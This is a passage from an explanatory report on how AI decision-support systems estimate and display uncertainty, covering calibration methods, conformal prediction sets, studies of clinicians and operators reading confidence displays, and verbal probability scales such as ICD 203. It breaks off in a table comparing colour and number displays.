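If *T* is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. With *T* = 2, the head scan's logits of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence in a bleed falls from 95% to 82%. To choose *T*, an analyst takes cases not used in training and finds the value that gives their true answers the highest probability overall. The model and its most probable answer don't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

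In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

Adjusting *T* alone can't correct every pattern of error. If the system behind Display C chooses between two answers, the best *T* is a little over 2, which changes 99% to about 90% and 90% to about 75%. That halves the ECE to about 0.07, but the first figure is now too low and the second is still too high. *Platt scaling* also fits a second number, which it adds to the rescaled logit, so it can recover the correct 95% and 65%.

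Neither method helps the system tell its right answers from its wrong ones when there are only two possible answers, since both keep the cases in the same order. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the medical models' stated confidence on open-ended questions. The average ECE of the mid-sized models fell from 0.419 to 0.042, but the AUROC did not change. Improving the AUROC requires new information, so they added a measure of whether an answer depended on the image, which existing methods estimate by altering the image and checking how the model's outputs change. This raised the AUROC by an average of 0.053 across the eight models, with larger gains on open-ended questions.

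Retraining the model can improve both calibration and discrimination. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two medical image models with a penalty similar to the Brier score and a signal of how much each answer relied on the image. They reduced calibration error by at least 60% and improved discrimination by at least 26% without losing accuracy.

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to retrain language models that read hospital notes and predict outcomes such as death within seven days of discharge. The model is first trained to convert each note into a list of numbers, so that software can find similar patients. Several small classifiers are then trained on these numbers, and their results are averaged. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the classifiers incur a penalty for being confident when wrong or uncertain when right.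 A further penalty pulls each patient's estimated risk towards the outcomes of similar patients, so if 3 of the 10 most similar patients died, the estimate is pulled towards 30%. The pull is strongest when the similar patients' outcomes are evenly mixed.

Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five prediction tasks, using past records from one American medical centre. For death within seven days, CURA lowered the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015 and raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.892. An ensemble and dropout barely changed the Brier score, giving 0.029 and 0.034 respectively. In *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, Wang told Miller that the original models often showed almost no uncertainty and that CURA assigned more uncertainty to difficult, high-risk cases.

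CURA's Brier score of 0.015 is worse than the score of about 0.009 that a display would get by giving every patient a risk of 0.88%, the share who died within seven days. CURA is much better than that display at identifying the patients in danger, so its worse score must come from poor calibration. This is likely because its training gives extra weight to rare outcomes, which tends to raise the estimated risks. Wang and colleagues compared CURA with ensembles and dropout but not with temperature or Platt scaling, which might have corrected much of the problem with little extra work.

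CURA's measure of uncertainty also adds less information than its name suggests, because it is the entropy of the predicted risk, which rises steadily as the risk goes from 0% to 50%. Sorting patients below 50% by uncertainty is therefore the same as sorting them by risk. So Wang and colleagues' finding that deaths are concentrated among the "uncertain" patients largely shows that the model ranks risk well.

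### Prediction sets

Instead of a percentage, a system can give a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used method, *split conformal prediction*. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

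1. For each held-out case, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct answer from 1. The result is the case's score, and a high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. In general, the position is the number of cases plus one, multiplied by the target and rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer and list those at or below the cut-off.

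Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a scan a 55% probability of showing a bleed, 30% calcium, 10% a tumour and 5% an imaging fault, the set is "bleed or calcium".

The method works because the new case is drawn from the same source as the other 99, so the score of its true answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the true answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce lists too long to be useful. Even when the lists are short, operators may still not make good use of them.

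The 90% guarantee holds on average across cases, not for each patient or target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. A method whose lists always contain the true answer for the first group and never for the second still meets the guarantee. In air defence, the second group might be allied helicopters. Calculating a separate cut-off for each group fixes this, but it requires enough held-out cases from each group and protects only the groups that someone has defined.

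The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of held-out cases the designers might have collected, so a particular system's long-run rate can be above or below the guaranteed one. With 99 held-out cases, that long-run rate will typically be between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, it will typically be between 88% and 92%.

### What makes confidence hard to measure

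The ECE depends on how the analyst chooses the bins. Suppose another display shows 85% for the first half of the 200 cases and 75% for the second, and the first figure is 10 points too low and the second 10 points too high. With a bin for each half, the ECE is 0.10. With a single bin from 70% to 90%, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. When a model is so overconfident that nearly all its answers fall in one or two bins, the other bins hold too few cases to be reliable. Byun and colleagues therefore preferred a version with equal numbers of cases in each bin. After Platt scaling, the medical models' error on open-ended questions was 0.100 with this version and 0.042 with ordinary bins. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

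Very high confidence is the hardest to check. If a system is right in all of 100 cases marked 99%, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system with that error rate would get 100 cases in a row right about one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate above 1% by the same standard takes about 300 correct cases in a row. A hospital may collect that many in a few months, but an air defence system that rarely encounters a real missile may never accumulate that many.

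Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in subgroups. The 100 cases that Display B marks 65% might include 50 from a new scanner, of which the system got 40 right, and 50 from an old one, of which it got 25 right. The 65% figure is accurate for the whole group, but too low for the new scanner (80%) and too high for the old one (50%). Analysts can check each subgroup separately, but each split leaves fewer cases in each bin.

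All these measures assume that someone knows the right answer. Fan lists disagreement between radiologists reading the same image as a separate source of uncertainty, and Agarwal and colleagues had to use the pooled opinion of five specialists as their standard. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and displays 99%, but the reference answers are wrong in 5% of cases. If there are two possible answers and the mistakes are independent, the system will agree with the reference only 94% of the time and will look overconfident. A system trained on the same experts' labels may share their mistakes and look better than it is. Byun and colleagues had another language model mark their models' answers, which could add errors, although they checked its marking against human experts.

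Dataset shift can make a confidence figure wrong even if it was accurate when the designers tested it. Suppose a detector gives some scans an 80% chance of showing a bleed, and this is correct at one hospital. The odds of a bleed in those scans are then 4 to 1. The hospital later uses the detector on patients whose odds of a bleed before the scan are only a quarter as high. If nothing else changes, the odds for scans flagged at 80% fall to 1 to 1, and the display should show 50%.

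Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of how different methods perform under shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original. However, most methods still produced high confidence when networks trained on handwritten digits received images from a different dataset. An ensemble is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't replace checking its confidence figures on cases from the place where people will use the system.

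Published research on military target recognition is at an earlier stage. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, describes current models as having "mismatched confidence and accuracy" and lists uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar targets as future work. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares calibration methods on a standard collection of 3,671 radar images, using between 10% and 100% of the training data. It warns that differences between training and test images are a serious problem for calibration, especially when the training set is small. A few thousand images from one collection are weak evidence of whether the results would hold for a new vehicle in a different landscape. Armed forces may have better unpublished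 results.

Confidence measures are less reliable against an adversary, who can deliberately change the kinds of cases a system sees. Calibration describes how often a system was right on past cases, and the conformal guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. An enemy who learns which disguises produce confident mistakes can keep using them, so that cases marked 95% are nearly always wrong. An ensemble may not help if all its networks learned the same weakness from the same data. The enemy could also present so many strange objects that the system marks everything as uncertain. Designers can test a system against people trying to fool it, but the results apply only to the tricks those people thought of.

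### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

An operator would benefit from knowing whether a doubtful result comes from a blurred image or from a patient unlike those in the system's training data. Several recent papers argue that the ensemble formula doesn't separate these two causes, although it seems to, and some argue that no method could in general.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose the training data have ruled out every model except two, one giving a 0% chance that a scan shows a bleed and the other 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still in contention. If it means distance from the training data,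 it depends on how far the scan is from those data.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty have a similar problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is random to most observers but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. A scan that is ambiguous to software using only the image may be clear to software that also reads the patient's history. Defenders of the distinction can reply that it makes sense for a specified model and dataset. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes roughly this view for most practical cases, but it treats radioactive decay as random under physical law, whatever the model.

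*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that isn't random can't be reduced by any amount of the kind of data a system meets in use, but can be removed by a single observation of another kind. For example, radar data may contain no information about whether a new type of aircraft belongs to an ally or the enemy. More radar tracks would not help, but one call to the ally would.

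The two uncertainties can also be hard to measure separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The "aleatoric" estimates were about as good as the "epistemic" ones for detecting unfamiliar images. A display with a separate gauge for each would often show the operator the same information twice.

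Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the ensemble formula only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) likewise argues that disagreement between models is not epistemic just because of where it appears in a formula, since the formula does not refer to learning or new data. Disagreement can still be useful as a warning. A design team can test whether high disagreement picks out scans from a new machine, and if it does, they can label those scans "unlike the training images" on the display without claiming to have measured epistemic uncertainty.

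Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead. They define uncertainty as the loss a person should expect even after choosing the best action, and its reducible part as how much new data would lower that loss. Suppose the doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 9 to a missed bleed. For a patient with a 50% chance of a bleed, the best action is to treat, with an expected loss of 0.5. At 10%, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.9, the highest the best action can have at any probability. Entropy is greatest for the patient at 50%, but this doctor has more to gain from another scan of the patient at 10%.

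## Choosing which uncertainty to show

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure doesn't show why a particular output is doubtful or what would resolve the doubt. A display can give other information about uncertainty alongside the figure or instead of it, but that information is useful only if it can change what the operator does next.

### What a display can show

In one invented case, hospital software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In another, software marks an object in a sonar image of the seabed, and the object could be a rock or a mine.

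| What the display shows | Sepsis alert | Sonar contact | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the label | "Sepsis, 30%" | "Rock, 40%" | Accept the label or check it |
| Probability of an event | 10% chance of needing intensive care within a day | 55% chance that the object is a mine of any type | Compare the probability with the decision threshold |
| Range for a quantity | Systolic blood pressure in an hour: 70 to 95 | Position: within 30 metres of the mark | Prepare for the worst value in the range |
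| Prediction set | Sepsis, heart failure or bleeding | Rock, mine or lobster pot | Choose a test that tells the listed answers apart |
| Missing or poor input data | No lactate result for 12 hours | Image blurred because the vessel was turning | Repeat the blood test or make another pass |
| Unfamiliarity of the case | Few transplant patients in the training data | Seabed unlike any in the training data | Rely more on an examination or on another sensor |
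| Doubt about the model as a whole | Many false alerts since the laboratory changed its equipment | Software built for a different sonar | Distrust the tool in every case until someone rechecks it |

Confidence in a label is easy to confuse with the probability of an event. Suppose the sonar software gives a 40% probability to a rock, 30% to one type of mine, 25% to another type and 5% to a lobster pot. The most probable label is "rock", but the object has a 55% chance of being a mine. A display that showed only "Rock, 40%" would leave out the 55%, which is the figure the crew needs.

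Missing data matters most when it could change the decision. Suppose a patient's risk of sepsis is 30% and the doctor starts treatment at any risk above 20%. The software has no recent result for lactate, which often rises in the blood during sepsis. One in three patients like this would have a high result, raising their risk to 70%, and the others would have a normal result, lowering their risk to 10%. The test would spare two in three patients an unnecessary treatment, provided they can safely wait for the result. If the software already has the lactate result and the risk is still 30%, the doctor should treat now. A display that showed only "30%" would look the same in both situations.

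Repeating a measurement helps less when the case is unfamiliar to the software. A second sonar pass over an unfamiliar seabed produces another unfamiliar image, whereas a camera on an underwater vehicle gives the crew a different kind of evidence. If the software was built for a different sonar, even its high confidence figures are suspect, including on familiar seabeds.

### Showing where the doubt comes from

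*Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with five clinicians who treat critically ill heart patients at a children's hospital. The interviews were about a model, not yet in use, that estimates the chance of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes from bedside measurements. All five clinicians wanted to know which measurements caused a change in the risk or in its uncertainty. Four said they paid less attention to a model's output when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor lead that had fallen off the patient.

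The clinicians also said they would reassess a patient whenever the predicted risk rose, however uncertain the figure was. But the source of the uncertainty could affect what they did next, such as sending someone to reattach a lead. These are the stated intentions of five people, and staff in a busy unit with many false alarms might act differently.

*The HEART Interface* (Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a display designed with clinicians over 16 months for an intensive care unit that treats patients after heart and chest surgery. The software estimates the risk of complications such as stroke and kidney failure, and gaps in a patient's data can make these estimates very uncertain. An overview of the unit sorts the risks into four coloured categories. It normally leaves out minimal risks, but includes one if the estimate is uncertain enough that the true risk could be moderate.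 A separate page for each patient gives every risk as a percentage with a range, and a dashed border marks any risk whose range extends into another category.

The dashed border appears only when the range crosses a category boundary, however wide or narrow the range is, so it draws attention to uncertainty that could change the patient's category. This is useful if the categories correspond to different kinds of care. A nurse can't tell from the range alone which missing test has widened it, so a display of this kind should also name the test. Nourani and colleagues had experts walk through the interface, which can reveal confusing features but does not measure whether staff make better decisions.

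Researchers in Canada are studying how to show operators that a case is unfamiliar to the software. The University of Waterloo's *Exploring Human-Artificial Intelligence Integration in Safety-Critical Domains* describes a project with Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence ministry's research agency. The project involves radiologists who look for possible cancers on X-rays and naval personnel who look for mines on sonar images. The researchers plan to show these experts the factors behind the software's confidence, especially how well its training data represent the image being examined. They expect this to help the experts judge when to trust the software and when to rely on their own expertise, but the project description gives no results.

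### Reactions to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Even when software can distinguish aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness in the data) from epistemic uncertainty (from limits in the model's knowledge), operators may not respond to them as designers intend. *Balancing the Unknown*, by Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, examines how people rely on AI advice under each kind. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI system's help. Participants relied on the AI's predictions less when shown either kind of uncertainty than when shown neither, and aleatoric uncertainty had the larger effect.

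This may be backwards, since a person is more likely to improve on a model that lacks knowledge than on one that faces random variation. But relying less on a model's prediction does not necessarily make a person's own prediction worse, and the right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the model and the participants were. Predicting insurance costs also differs greatly from reading a scan or a radar track, where an expert may have seen many similar cases.

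### Prediction sets in use

A prediction set can help an operator choose the next test. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast tumour for which the software listed three possible answers. Two were subtypes that have hormone receptors but differ in their level of HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The third was "indeterminate". A doctor could see from this list that the HER2 level was in doubt and order a test for it before choosing a treatment.

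Across four classification tasks in the same study, the sets contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the software's top answer was wrong. A high figure is expected, because the method makes the sets long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. For example, if the top answer is always in the set and is right in 60 of 100 cases, and the sets contain the right answer in 92, they include it in 32 of the 40 cases where the top answer is wrong, or 80%. The doctor still has to work out which of the listed answers is right.

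A set also leaves out how probable each answer is. If the software lists every answer with a probability of at least 15%, it gives the set "bleed or calcium" for a scan with an 80% chance of a bleed and a 16% chance of calcium. It gives the same set for a scan with a 45% chance of each. A surgeon who operates only when the chance of a bleed is above 70% needs to tell these scans apart. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is therefore unclear, whereas a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision.

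Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets on 450 members of the public. Each person either named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most probable answers, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. Participants learned the right answer after each response.

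| Task | Average number of answers in a set | Sets containing the right answer | Accuracy of the model's top answer | People with sets compared with the model's top answer | Time compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 83.3% | More accurate | No significant difference |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 67.2% | Less accurate | No significant difference |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 91.1% | Less accurate | Faster |

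In all three tasks, people with prediction sets were more accurate than people with no help and people with lists of three. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, against 55.4% with lists of three. But they would have been right about 67% of the time if they had always accepted the model's top answer. They couldn't do this when a set contained several answers, because the display didn't show which one the model gave the highest probability.

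The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The cases that produced long sets were also the hardest for people who had no help. A long set is therefore a reasonable sign that a case is difficult, but it does little to help people solve it. The experiment had no group that saw a single answer with a confidence percentage, so it cannot show whether sets work better.

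Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each participant in their online experiment labelled 16 images from a pool of 80, some of which the researchers had corrupted in one of five ways to make them unlike the training images. On easy images, participants were no more accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed-length list, and were sometimes less accurate. Sets helped somewhat on the unfamiliar images, especially when the sets were small. Designers can't count on this advantage, because the guarantee behind the sets doesn't cover such images.

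An earlier paper, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), also found that prediction sets helped people, but some sets were too long to be useful. The researchers therefore proposed a method that leaves some cases to the human expert and shows prediction sets for the rest. Cresswell and colleagues object that the paper's trial used hand-picked images, to which the guarantee does not apply.

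### Combining a forecast with a rating of the model

Some doubts about a model are hard to put into numbers. A forecaster may know that a region has few weather stations without knowing how much this affects the forecast. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, tested whether people can combine a forecast's probabilities with a verbal rating of the forecast itself.

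In one experiment, 90 people decided, on each of 48 imaginary nights, whether to send blankets to alpaca farms in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them before a freeze cost $6,000, so participants should have sent them whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six. A graph showed the possible temperatures as 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. For the first 12 nights, participants saw only the graph. For the other 36, a line of text also gave the forecasters' confidence in the forecast as high, medium or low.

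Participants were more cautious when the forecasters were less confident. On average, they took more risk than the graph justified when forecasts had no confidence rating, and less when the rating was low. But individuals varied widely. About half (46) changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets by no more than 1°F between unrated and low-confidence forecasts, while 17 changed it by more than 2°F.

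In a second experiment with another 90 people, the spread of temperatures on the graph also varied. The spread affected decisions more than the forecasters' confidence rating did, perhaps because it was easier to see. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of participants were less cautious with a low rating than with none. Yet participants' judgments of how trustworthy the forecasts were followed the confidence rating and hardly changed with the spread.

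Padilla and colleagues recommend showing a confidence rating with the forecast whenever possible. Their evidence is limited, because participants always saw the unrated forecasts first and may have become more cautious with practice. "Low confidence" also has no exact meaning, so nobody can calculate how much more cautious that rating should have made them.

A low rating can make people more or less cautious, depending on the forecast. In the first experiment in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), 296 people decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit before high winds could start a wildfire. Given the payoffs, switching it off was the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above about 35%. A low rating made people more likely to switch off the circuit when the forecast showed a 25% chance, but less likely when it showed 50% or 75%. A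 second experiment, with 314 people, found broadly the same pattern.

People seem to have given a low-confidence forecast less weight, whichever way it pointed. This pushed them towards worse decisions, because the outcomes that determined their bonuses matched the percentages in the forecasts. Discounting a forecast would have been sensible if it had been less reliable than its percentages implied.

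A doctor could make the same mistake with a sepsis alert. If the software's 30% estimate already accounts for the new laboratory equipment, a separate "low confidence" warning leads the doctor to count the same doubt twice. If it does not, the designers should correct the estimate when they have enough data. Until then, a warning that names the equipment is more useful than a general rating, because the doctor can check whether the problem affects this patient.

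### Ambiguity and ignorance in combat identification

Software that tracks many objects has a further problem, because it may lose track of which object a piece of evidence belongs to. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, separates four problems:

- *Uncertainty*: the evidence about an object is imprecise.
- *Ambiguity*: the evidence could belong to more than one object.
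- *Conflict*: different sources disagree.
- *Ignorance*: the object may be of a type that is not on the software's list.

Most classifiers divide a total probability of 100% among the answers on their list. The *transferable belief model* can also assign belief to "none of the known types", or to a group of answers, such as "civil or military", without dividing it between them.

Suppose the software has 90% belief that one aircraft is civil and 10% that it is military, and the reverse for a second aircraft. Their tracks cross, and the radar can no longer tell which is which. Farrell says that systems have usually either marked both as unknown, which discards what the operator knew, or kept the old labels, which are then as likely to be wrong as right. The transferable belief model instead combines the two sets of beliefs, which gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in "civil" and the same in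 "military". The remaining 0.82 goes to "civil or military", so the software reports each track as "aircraft".

This gives the operator more information than "unknown" would, and the operator can act on it by checking either aircraft with another sensor. If that sensor identifies one as civil, the other must be the military one. The display should also show that the tracks have crossed. Otherwise, an operator might rely on a photograph taken before the crossing and fire on the civil aircraft.

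Farrell illustrates ignorance with a well-known puzzle. One doctor says that a patient's headaches are 99% likely to be migraine and 1% likely to be a stroke, and another says they are 99% likely to be allergies and 1% likely to be a stroke. Standard methods multiply the two doctors' probabilities for each diagnosis and rescale the results to total 100%. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so it gets 100%. The transferable belief model does not rescale, so it gives stroke 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to a cause that neither doctor considered.

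That answer is more sensible, but it assumes that the doctors disagree because their list is incomplete, when one of them may be wrong. The same problem appears in the aircraft example when a sensor later supports "military" for the second track with 90% belief and "civil" with 10%. The new combined belief is 81.9% military, 9.1% civil and 9% "none of the known types", although both aircraft are of known types. The 9% comes entirely from conflict between imperfect evidence. Farrell's method removes it before a decision by rescaling the other figures to 90% and 10%. A display that showed the 9% as the chance of a new type of aircraft would mislead the operator. "Sources disagree or type unknown" would be a more accurate label.

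### How much to show at once

Farrell advises against listing every possible identity with its confidence figure, because an operator under pressure may not have time to compare them. The software instead shows a broader class, such as "military aircraft", when this loses little detail. This is reasonable, but it could hide an important difference, such as whether the aircraft can carry a particular weapon. Designers therefore need to choose the classes with the operator's possible actions in mind.

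In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts improved participants' understanding of the system and reduced the mental effort of using it. These two changes accounted for the effect on appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

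Jaki and colleagues conclude that showing a moderate amount of information works best. Their results support showing some information rather than none, but give less reason to prefer a moderate amount to a large one. The larger amount did not make the system seem more transparent, but perceived transparency did not explain any of the effect on reliance. The experiment also divided only 101 people among three groups, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two amounts.

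## Percentages, words, colour categories and marked text

The simplest confidence displays put a number, a word or a colour next to the system's output. They are small and quick to read, but most are less precise than the probability the system calculated.

### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage preserves almost all the information in the system's confidence estimate. The operator can compare it directly with the decision threshold, and a hospital can check it against outcomes. But it can look more exact than it is. If a design team has checked calibration on only a few hundred cases, "83.7%" is no more informative than "about 85%".

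The usual alternative is a frequency, such as "8 in 10". The case for frequencies comes largely from problems in which people have to combine several rates. With the earlier bleed detector, for example, a radiologist might learn that 5% of scans show a bleed and that the detector flags 80% of those and 4.2% of the rest. Few people can work out from these percentages that only half of the flags are correct, but it is obvious from the counts for 1,000 scans (80 flags, 40 of them correct). Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that people understand such frequencies better than probabilities, along with later reviews that recommend giving both. But a confidence figure is already the result of the calculation, so the operator has no rates to combine, and "8 in 10" and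 "80%" are about equally easy to understand.

The best-known evidence for expressing an AI program's confidence as a frequency is weaker than it looks. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 images of skin marks as cancer or benign, first alone and then with an AI program's answer. One group wasn't shown the program's confidence, and the others saw it as an uncorrected percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. When people disagreed with the program, only those who saw frequencies switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher.

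However, the frequency sentence also changed the content. For an image with 72% confidence, people read that the program would label 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. A program that always gives the more probable label would call all 100 benign and be right about 72 of them. Cao and colleagues had in effect multiplied the confidence by itself, which exaggerates differences. Confidence figures of 95% and 60% would give final counts of 90 and 36. This may be why people in the frequency group responded more strongly to the program's confidence.

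Frequencies also didn't protect people from bad advice. Participants who had disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it 12 times out of 21 with frequencies and 8 times out of 18 with no confidence information, a difference that could easily be chance. The program's uncorrected confidence in one of its three errors was 94%, so people who followed its confidence would have accepted that error in any format. Participants who saw frequencies didn't feel they understood the program's confidence any better.

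Zukerman and Maruf compared percentages with frequencies more cleanly. Their 86 participants imagined living in a retirement village where an AI program predicts heart disease. Some read that the program was "90% confident", and others also read that it had been right about 180 of 200 similar residents. A confidence of 90% made people more willing to accept a prediction, and 65% made them less willing. Adding the frequency made no significant difference. But when 29 people saw both versions for four residents each and were asked which would help them decide better, they chose the frequency version 90 times and the plain percentage 10 times. They always saw the frequency version second and it included the percentage, so they may simply have preferred more information.

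Unlike a percentage, a count shows how much evidence there is. If a system was right in 18 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. For 180 of 200, the range is about 85% to 93%. Participants who saw only the frequency version seemed to take this into account, since they were more willing to accept a prediction when the group was 200 and less willing when it was 20. However, the researchers paired each group size with particular predictions, so the size may not be the only reason. Designers should show a percentage and add a count when they have a real one, because "in 100 cases like this" adds nothing to the percentage if nobody has counted 100 cases.

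### Words

Many people find words such as "likely" more natural than numbers, but they don't agree on what the words mean. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

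US intelligence agencies now have a fixed vocabulary, set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) Analysts must describe likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
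| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A fixed vocabulary lets readers check verbal forecasts against outcomes, since between 55% and 80% of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. It works only if writers and readers remember the definitions. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article by a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments, estimates that only a tiny percentage of them used the official scale. The article itself treats "likely" as stronger than "probable", although the directive defines them as equal, and uses "quite unlikely" for anything under 30%. It proposes replacing the seven bands with four, which would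 be easier to remember but less precise.

Even a doctor who knows the scale perfectly may not be able to tell from a term whether to act. If the doctor should act on any chance of a bleed above 10%, "very unlikely" is too broad, because it covers both 6% and 15%. Human analysts often have no exact figure, so a broad term may reflect what they know. Software, however, starts with a number, and turning it into a word only removes detail. If an organisation requires the words, the display can show both, as in "likely (70%)".

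ODNI uses "confidence" to describe how well supported a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of its sources, and bans analysts from giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An intelligence analyst who sees "hostile, high confidence" on a screen could therefore think that the label is based on good evidence, when the software has only calculated a high probability. "Probability 90%" would be clearer to the analyst.

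NATO forces use a separate code for information from human sources. According to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), intelligence officers grade the reliability of the source and the credibility of the message on six-point scales. *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the code for use in software, labels sources from A, "completely reliable", to E, "unreliable", and messages from 1, "confirmed by other sources", to 5, "improbable". Grades F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

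The two grades resemble a system's overall reliability and its confidence in a particular case, so a display could borrow the idea. A detector that is usually right could have a good letter grade and still give a doubtful result a poor number. The code also includes a way to record "I don't know", which much medical software lacks. But none of its labels has a percentage, so nobody can check whether "usually reliable" sources are right as often as they should be. A reader unfamiliar with the code might also think F is worse than E, when it only means that the source is unknown.

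Two-part grades are also hard to read consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rate information with different combinations of grades. People's repeated ratings of the same information varied more when one grade was high and the other low than when the two were moderately consistent. Their ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the source's grade than on the message's. If operators read an automated system's grades in the same way, a good overall record could lead them to trust an output that the system marks as doubtful.

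### Colour categories

Traffic-light colours are quick to read, but they hide every difference within a category and exaggerate small differences across a boundary. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared colours with numbers in an online experiment with 104 people. Participants played customer-service staff for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, they chose one of eight prepared replies ranked by an AI system. Beside each reply, 53 participants saw a decimal score and 51 saw a green, yellow or red light.

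The groups did about equally well on seven of the emails. On the other three, the differences went in both directions:

| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Colours of the top two replies | Correct with numbers | Correct with colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Not reported | Not reported | 51 of 53 (96%) | 41 of 51 (80%) |
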